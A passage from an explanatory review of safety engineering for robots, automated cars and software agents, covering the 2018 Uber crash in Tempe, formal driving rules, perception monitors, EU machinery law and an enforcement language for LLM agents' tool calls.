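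In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and listed control methods for falls and hardware failures among the recent trends. Sárosi also found that researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards.

Zhong and colleagues assume that a checked braking manoeuvre is available in every normal operating state. This is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but it is the hardest part to prove for a walking robot, because the time it needs to stop varies over each stride. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing, at random moments, a robot's permission to act and comparing what it does with the approved plan. This test would suit walking robots well because it could reveal weak points in the stride, though it could not prove that there are none.

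### Standards for self-balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover general-purpose robots. According to BSI's summary of the proposal for a new standard, the existing standard for driverless factory trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, which the responsible committee is reviewing. Its requirements can still change, and it would normally have to pass a wider vote by national standards bodies before publication. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project, which began in January 2026. The finished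 standard will cover only industrial settings, so it will not apply to humanoid robots in homes.

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on plans for several mandatory national standards, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. One would set ethical design requirements for humanoid robots, and two others would cover their mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and is about whether to write these standards, so manufacturers do not yet have any new requirements to meet.

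The article describes only the ethics project in detail. Under it, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would also have to protect personal data and carry an identification code that nobody can alter. These rules limit how a robot treats people, which collision filters do not cover. Rules on falling and stopping would fit naturally in the mechanical standard, but the article gives only that standard's title.

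The three projects are part of a larger plan. A draft guideline from August 2026 proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing and grading their abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July. It wants humanoids in regular use in selected workplaces by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them on a scale of tens of thousands. Many humanoids could therefore be at work before a mandatory standard defines how they must stop.

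## The 2018 Uber test-car death and protection that relies on perception

A filter that keeps a machine away from people must detect where they are and which way they are moving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a woman in the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software never identified that she was walking across its path. The woman, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), died at the scene.

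The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

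### The last six seconds

The car had eight radars, 11 cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The table follows the car's own log.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
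| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
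| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate a velocity from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had Herzberg crossing the road. The software could have predicted that from her measured velocity if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

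The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the crash was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

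The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. To stop from 19.3 metres per second in that distance, it needed to brake at 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared. The road surface would have allowed about 9. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, because the braking built up so slowly. Braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have reduced it to about 18.

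The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Factory workers often bypass safeguards informally, but here the two companies had arranged the shutoff. They did so because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for deciding between the two systems' commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated upper speed limit for pedestrians was 43 miles per hour, roughly the car's speed at that moment. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by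 driving the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Perception, design, supervision and management

The NTSB treated the wrong classifications as a foreseeable weakness of an experimental system, since identifying objects is difficult for any automated car. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and operators reported encountering them, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

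The design made that weakness dangerous because the software did not keep Herzberg's earlier positions, which it could have used to measure her movement without classifying her correctly. The NTSB also found that programming the car not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk, as did switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

That left the operator as the only protection. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

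It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She was supervising alone, unlike the safety pilots on the X-62A, and the alert came too late to help.

Uber's management had made this failure more likely. About five months earlier, the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though occasional checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in under a year. It had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there,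 possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber later restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking switched on and changed its radar frequencies to prevent interference. It also kept an object's history when the software reclassified it, removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and braked in time.

### What a formal driving rule would have added

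A formal rule can specify when a car must brake, so that engineers do not have to rely on a learned planner to decide. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it cannot guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

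For following another car, RSS calculates the distance needed in the worst case it considers reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as b_max. The car behind accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or more. With v_r and v_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 3, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least

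10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The front car is already stationary | 68 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at b_min or more within the response time. A proof by induction, like the one for the robot arm's braking manoeuvres, shows that the rear car never hits the car in front, but it fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because cautious ones make the road safer but slow traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved that the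 model prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

RSS also requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who entered the road at a safe distance, even where cars have priority. Herzberg was already in the road when the car detected her from 107 metres away. With the values above, the car needed 68 metres to stop. Given her true movement, the rule would have required the car to respond about 3.6 seconds before impact, and the car would have stopped in time.

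The rule would have had little effect until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane. The sensors had located her earlier, but the software got her type, velocity and future path wrong. It treated her as either a stationary object in another lane or a vehicle driving along that lane, and neither gives a car a reason to brake.

Applying RSS during design would still have shown the effect of the one-second delay. Counting the delay as part of the response time raises ρ from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the stopping distance from 68 to 108 metres. That is about the distance at which the car first detected her, so a car with the delay would have had to drive more slowly to satisfy the rule.

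### Monitors for learned perception

One way to catch perception errors is to compare independent sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with the car treating a situation as safe only if at least two agree. If each misses a danger with probability p per hour, the chance that at least two miss it is at most

3cp²,

where c measures how far their failures coincide and is 1 if they are independent. To reach one dangerous miss in a billion hours with c = 1, each subsystem may fail once in about 55,000 hours. Engineers can test that with recorded driving, whereas testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours.

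The weak point is c. If all three subsystems always fail together, c is 1/p and the vote adds nothing. Tests of around 100,000 hours can measure how often each subsystem fails, but are far too short to show that joint failures happen only once in a billion hours. Several kinds of sensor are not enough either. Uber's car had three, but its software merged their data into one classification of each object and discarded the object's history whenever that classification changed.

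A consistency check looks for outputs that cannot all be true. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg moved about 9 metres sideways while the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay still. A monitor that kept all of an object's positions, even when its classification changed, could have flagged this and slowed the car. The software also switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which was another warning sign. Consistency checks miss consistent errors, such as classifying a pedestrian as a signpost every time.

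Other monitors measure how far an input differs from the training data. They can warn when an input is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, and the network may still misread a familiar one. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) object that an earlier filter, UNISafe, can keep a machine out of safe places because it treats unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid.

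### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is the method that sized the regions around a person's joints in the camera-based version of SARA shield. To find the margin, an engineer measures the network's error in each of n calibration cases and sorts the errors by size. For a permitted miss rate α, the margin q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If C(X) is the set of answers within q of the network's prediction for a new input X, the true answer Y satisfies

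P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose an engineer has 999 measured errors in pedestrians' positions and wants 99 per cent coverage. The margin is the 990th smallest error, say 0.6 metres, so the car keeps clear of a circle with that radius around each predicted position. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99 per cent chance of falling within the margin.

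This works for any network, however poor, but only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Calibrating on daytime data and then driving at night breaks this assumption. So does a sequence of video frames, because each frame depends on the one before and on what the car has just done.

Even when the assumption holds, the 99 per cent is an average over all scenes. Suppose 98 per cent of scenes are ordinary and 2 per cent show someone pushing a bicycle at night. A margin that always works in the ordinary scenes but only half the time in the others has a coverage of

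0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

The detector meets the guarantee exactly but misses half of the people with bicycles. The grouping of errors also matters, because a miss rate of 1 per cent could mean one bad frame in every hundred, which a car can usually tolerate, or one scene in a hundred in which every frame is wrong.

### A threshold that adapts to errors

Huriot and colleagues' filter, ACoFi, adjusts itself to changing conditions during operation. A network uses camera images to score how safe the next action is. If the score falls below a threshold, a second learned policy, trained to avoid danger, takes over. With a fixed threshold, such a filter reacts too late whenever the network overestimates safety. ACoFi therefore compares each predicted score with the one calculated after the next image arrives, and raises the threshold if the predictions have been too high.

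ACoFi does this by updating a working miss rate:

α_next = α_now + λ(α − e),

where α is the target rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each such error lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each acceptable prediction raises it by 0.01. A lower rate means a larger margin. The two effects balance when one prediction in five is wrong, so the long-run error rate settles at the target, even if conditions change.

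The team tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. Each result is the average of 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the cautious policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At its strictest setting, ACoFi allowed a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold. But filtering also greatly reduced the number of goals, by four-fifths even with the fixed threshold.

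Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. In the long run, the task policy's actions lead to scores below the safety threshold in at most a fraction α of steps. Individual violations can still occur, and in the example above the error rate could still be 17 percentage points from the target after 100 steps. The guarantee also concerns the network's own score, so an "unsafe" step in the table is one with a negative score and need not involve a collision. If the camera misses an obstacle both before and after the action, both scores may look safe and ACoFi will record no error.

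### When the controller and the monitor share a camera

Common-cause failure can cancel most of the benefit of a second layer of protection. Suppose a controller and its monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail once in a million encounters. If glare on a shared camera causes a tenth of each one's misses, both fail about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often. Better monitoring software would barely change that rate, because it cannot detect a person who does not appear in the image.

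Separate cameras do not help against errors that come from shared training. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both lack examples of people pushing bicycles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Towards Safe World Models*, which discusses systems that use one learned model both to choose actions and to predict their consequences. In their view, a learned evaluator provides useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. This problem also complicates certifying learned person detectors under European machinery law.

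In Tempe, Volvo's braking system had its own sensors and software from a different developer, so it was much more independent of Uber's system than another check inside that system would have been. The operator's eyes were also independent of it. Both protections were available in the car, but Uber's design disabled Volvo's braking system, and its management neglected the operator's role as a safeguard.

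Two independent systems also produce more false alarms if either can brake on its own. A needless emergency stop at speed can cause a rear-end collision, so designers cannot just keep adding detectors to catch every danger. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, but requires a third system.

Driverless taxis have no operator on board, so the car needs its own backup. Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, describes a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system that can brake if the main software misses something. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company and does not separate the effect of the backup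 from that of better perception. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents over that distance, at the rate of about one per 30 million miles given by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

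## The EU Machinery Regulation and machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell new machines in the European Union will have to follow Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and adds rules for machines that learn. Under section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, the control system of such a machine must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The regulation requires limits on the machine's behaviour but lets the manufacturer choose how to enforce them.

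The Regulation covers factory and warehouse robots but excludes ordinary road vehicles, such as Uber's test car, and machines built for military use. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) notes that the Regulation avoids the terms "robot" and "AI" and refers instead to autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour". Lawyers and engineers disagree about what "self-evolving" includes.

### A warehouse robot retrained every month

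A wheeled robot, for example, might carry crates through aisles where people also walk. A trained policy chooses its route and speed, and the manufacturer retrains the policy every month on recordings from the whole fleet. A conventional laser scanner stops the robot when something enters the detection field in front of it. A separate monitor stops the robot if its speed exceeds 1.5 metres per second.

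The manufacturer has to define the robot's task and movement space, for example as carrying crates of up to 50 kilograms along marked aisles. The space is fairly easy to enforce, because a separate positioning system can stop the robot at the boundary whatever the policy commands. The task is harder to enforce. A robot that learns to push a stuck pallet aside is acting outside its task, but a position check would not prevent this because the robot stays in its aisle. The rule's wording allows no failure rate, although under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as it can.

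Fixed limits for safety functions matter because the scanner's protection depends on the robot's speed. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second it needs

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.2 metres

to stop, so a detection field of 1.5 metres protects someone standing still, with 30 centimetres to spare. At 2 metres per second it would need about 1.9 metres and would hit them. The Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. On this robot, the speed limit and the detection field belong in a separate controller that the policy and its monthly updates cannot alter.

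The ban on hazardous self-modification would matter more if the robot adjusted its own network every night, because the manufacturer would need to show that no adjustment could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer could rely largely on the scanner and speed monitor to show this. Without them, it would have to predict what the robot might learn.

The machine must also be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years. For this robot, the decision data would show when something entered the scanner's field and whether the robot stopped. The policy is not safety software, so its monthly versions need not go into the five-year log, but a separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of any change to its software. If a camera with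 learned software replaced the scanner and the manufacturer retrained that software monthly, the log would cover 60 versions.

Finally, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. Nobody can remove a single unsafe behaviour from a neural network by editing a line of code, so the manufacturer needs cruder corrections, such as lowering the speed limit, closing an aisle to the robot or reloading an earlier version of the network.

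The rules on fixed limits and self-modification apply to all machines, while those on movement space, recorded decisions and correction apply only to machines that operate with some autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic".

Retraining the robot every month does not automatically make it a new product in law. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. According to the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, the assessment should also cover planned software updates. If the warehouse's owner makes an unplanned change, such as retraining the robot to drive twice as fast, and the robot then needs another scanner and changes to its safety controls, the owner has made a "substantial modification" and must assess the robot again as if they were its manufacturer.

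### Who has to check the machine

The robot's manufacturer can do the assessment itself, because Annex I, the list of products with stricter procedures, does not include warehouse robots. However, Part A of the annex does include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

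Manufacturers of Part B products, which include conventional devices for detecting people, do not need a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a product a legal presumption of conformity. The table assumes that the learned camera counts as self-evolving.

| Arrangement | Who assesses it |
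|---|---|
| Robot with a learned route planner behind a conventional scanner | The robot's manufacturer |
| Conventional scanner sold separately as a safety component | The scanner's manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover it fully |
| Learned camera sold separately to detect people and stop robots | A notified body |
| Learned camera built into the robot and not sold separately | A notified body, for the camera system only |
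| Robot that contains a learned camera already certified as a safety component | The robot's manufacturer |

Whether a network needs outside assessment depends on its role, regardless of its size or complexity. A huge network that plans routes doesn't need it as long as conventional equipment protects people, but a small network that determines whether a machine stops for them does. The recitals justify the stricter treatment by such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

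### Is a frozen model self-evolving?

Most networks in machines stop learning before the customer receives the machine. The manufacturer trains the network, fixes its parameters and installs the same copy in every machine. If such a network does not count as "self-evolving", most cameras that use learned networks do not need a notified body under Part A.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks count because the risk comes from behaviour a system has learned, whether or not it is still learning. The reasons in the recitals support this reading, since a frozen network depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

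The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports the narrower reading, because a network does not evolve once its maker has frozen it. A presentation by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate parts of the Regulation's concept of AI. If every trained network were self-evolving, mentioning self-evolving behaviour separately would add nothing.

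The recital does not make clear whether a frozen network is exempt. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network cannot learn or evolve, but it is debatable whether it was "programmed" in the recital's sense. The warehouse robot is a harder case because its manufacturer planned from the start to retrain its network every month. Each version is frozen, but the robot's behaviour changes with each retraining. On the narrow reading, the robot is not evolving by itself because the manufacturer is changing it.

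The Commission has not yet published guidance on this. The group writing its guide to the Regulation assigned AI-powered safety functions to a subgroup, which had 41 members by November 2025 and planned to have draft texts ready by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By April 2026, the subgroup's leader had written a "base" proposal because of the "wide variety of positions" (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November 2026, but that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the AI chapter. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so courts could interpret the law differently.

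Until there is an answer, a cautious manufacturer would treat a frozen person-detecting camera as self-evolving and involve a notified body. That takes time and money, but a manufacturer that skips this step and later learns it was required could be unable to sell the robot.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 classifies AI by its role in relation to the safety function and does not use the word "self-evolving". This classification gives engineers a more practical way to describe the warehouse robot.

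| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Camera network that stops the robot for people |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, with automatic decisions | Tool that writes safety code by itself |
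| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, without automatic decisions | Tool that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Route planner that changes how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so it cannot affect it | Network that forecasts next week's orders |

As with backup controllers for aircraft, a retrained planner at level C cannot switch off the scanner, but it may make the robot rely on it more often. After each retraining, the manufacturer therefore needs to check how often the scanner intervenes, even though the scanner has not changed.

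The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. No such methods are known for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in Class I. A camera network is at best in Class II, and the manufacturer has to find and justify the extra methods.

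ISO's earlier report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, is less useful here because it excludes learning inside safety sensors. TR 5469 covers such sensors but contains no binding requirements. The three planned parts of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, cover requirements, guidance and worked examples, and were still drafts in 2025. Even after publication, TS 22440 would not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

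### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a learned camera and wants to show that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁶ or more with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be at most 5 per cent:

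e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours.

One robot would need 342 years of continuous driving. A fleet can divide that driving among its robots, but with monthly retraining each robot has only about 730 hours before the next version arrives.

| Required rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Robots needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (PL b) | 300,000 | 410 |
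| Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (PL c) | 1 million | 1,400 |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour (PL d) | 3 million | 4,100 |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (PL e) | 30 million | 41,000 |

By the time 4,100 robots had finished testing a version for PL d, its replacement would be ready and the count would start again. These figures also assume no dangerous failures, and a single one raises the requirement for PL d to about 4.7 million hours.

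A camera that only just meets the requirement would almost certainly fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate has to be about 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

A learned camera's failures are also systematic, unlike the random failures of worn hardware. If its network misses people in dark clothing, every copy of the robot will miss them, and the failure rate will depend on how many people wear dark clothing. The test hours therefore have to be representative of the conditions in which the robot will work. Three million hours in well-lit, nearly empty aisles would be poor evidence of how the camera would perform in a busy warehouse at night.

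Counting encounters instead of hours can help. If ten people an hour step in front of the robot, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means missing one person in 10 million, and the manufacturer needs 30 million encounters without a miss. Collecting them still takes 3 million hours, but once the manufacturer has the recordings, 100 computers that each replay ten encounters a second can test a new version in about eight hours.

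Replay has two weaknesses. If developers use the recordings to improve the network, it will fit those recordings, and a good score on them will be weaker evidence of how it handles new encounters. The recordings also show people as the old planner approached them. A new planner may drive through different aisles or turn corners more sharply, so people come into the camera's view later and from other angles. Retraining the planner can therefore weaken the evidence for a camera network that has not changed. Fixed limits on speed and routes reduce this problem by keeping new encounters similar to the recorded ones.

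Reusing a small dataset many times does not make it more representative, and the PL d estimate for the camera-based SARA shield also has this weakness.

### Should a learned component protect people?

DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), states that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. These systems are deterministic at their core, but can seem unpredictable from outside because they are sensitive to very small changes in conditions. In a set of principles on AI, DGUV accepts learned assistance systems that support people, but does not allow designers to count them as safety functions.

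A learned camera may therefore warn a forklift driver, but the designer may not leave out another protective measure because of it. On the warehouse robot, the camera could trigger extra stops but never cancel a stop triggered by the scanner. If the camera missed someone, the scanner would still protect them. The manufacturer could also retrain the camera without proving 3 million hours again, because the safety case would not depend on it.

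The restriction reduces the robot's working time, because a conventional scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet and stops the robot for both. If the robot stops 30 times an hour for ten seconds each, it loses 5 minutes, or about 8 per cent of the hour. If 27 of those stops are for pallets, a camera that could override the scanner would recover 4.5 minutes. But if the camera mistook a person for a pallet, that person would lose the scanner's protection, so the camera would need to be as reliable as the scanner.

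The case for admitting learned components is stronger where no conventional sensor can do the job. A typical safety scanner monitors one horizontal plane and may miss someone leaning into the robot's path above it. Suppose a forklift driver overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 and a camera detects 90% of those. Together they miss one in 100,000, even though the camera is far too unreliable to meet any high performance level. A rule that kept such cameras out until they could pass a test of 3 million hours would lead to more deaths. This calculation assumes that the driver stays as alert as before, but people can become less attentive when a machine is also watching, as Uber's operator in Tempe did.

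DGUV's position already permits that camera in an assisting role, so the disagreement is about whether a learned component may replace conventional protection. The Regulation does not rule this out, since Part A would be pointless if learned safety functions were banned, but a notified body must be convinced first. For the warehouse robot, the evidence favours keeping the scanner. Its protection is unaffected by retraining, and losing 8 per cent of working time is a modest burden compared with running 4,100 test robots.

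### The change of July 2026

Until July 2026, a safety camera with learned behaviour was due to be covered directly by both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

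*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, and the new law gives overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as a reason for the change. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can also use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity for high-risk systems.

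The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the change. Its article in Social Europe, *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that workers now face a "two-year limbo" in which standards cannot replace missing legal duties.

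The complaint about a limbo is only partly justified. The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so the transfer creates no gap if the Commission meets its deadline. From January 2027, section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation will also require machines with self-evolving behaviour to record safety decisions, which is close to what the forklift driver lacked. The ETUC therefore overstates when it writes that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the manufacturer has to provide that data only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the driver and the safety representative may never see it. Unlike the AI Act, section 1.2.1 also has no rules on the quality of training data.

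The union's concern about definitions is more serious. The July law changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component and explained that systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience do not perform a safety function. An emergency brake clearly performs one, but a camera sold as "driver assistance" is a less clear case because the manufacturer determines its intended purpose. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so manufacturers should not be able to avoid the rules through labelling alone.

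Consumers may have less protection than workers under either arrangement. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, so a home robot whose behaviour is learned could fall outside the Regulation's rules on movement space.

The dispute over frozen models also affects the new requirements. The delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. For machinery, that generally means safety components in products that need third-party assessment. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for classifying systems but no exhaustive list. If a camera with a frozen model is not self-evolving, it may not need a notified body, and the requirements on training data, quality management and incident reporting due in 2028 would then probably not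 apply to it either.

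## Rules enforced on the actions of software agents

A warehouse robot's task is harder to enforce than limits on where it can move. A software agent's task is easier to check. The agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a database or an email program, and another program can inspect each call's name and arguments before the call runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules about such calls and a program that enforces them.

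### One rule in full

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer questions from its customer records. The agent may read the records but not delete them. In AgentSpec's notation, the rule could look like this:

```
rule @protect_records
trigger
    RecordsQuery
check
    is_delete_command
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a call to the database tool. The check is a short Python function that a developer writes and that returns true or false. If it returns true, AgentSpec carries out the response, here ending the task, before the call runs. A rule can also ask a person for approval, run a fixed action, or tell the language model about the violation so that it can propose something else.

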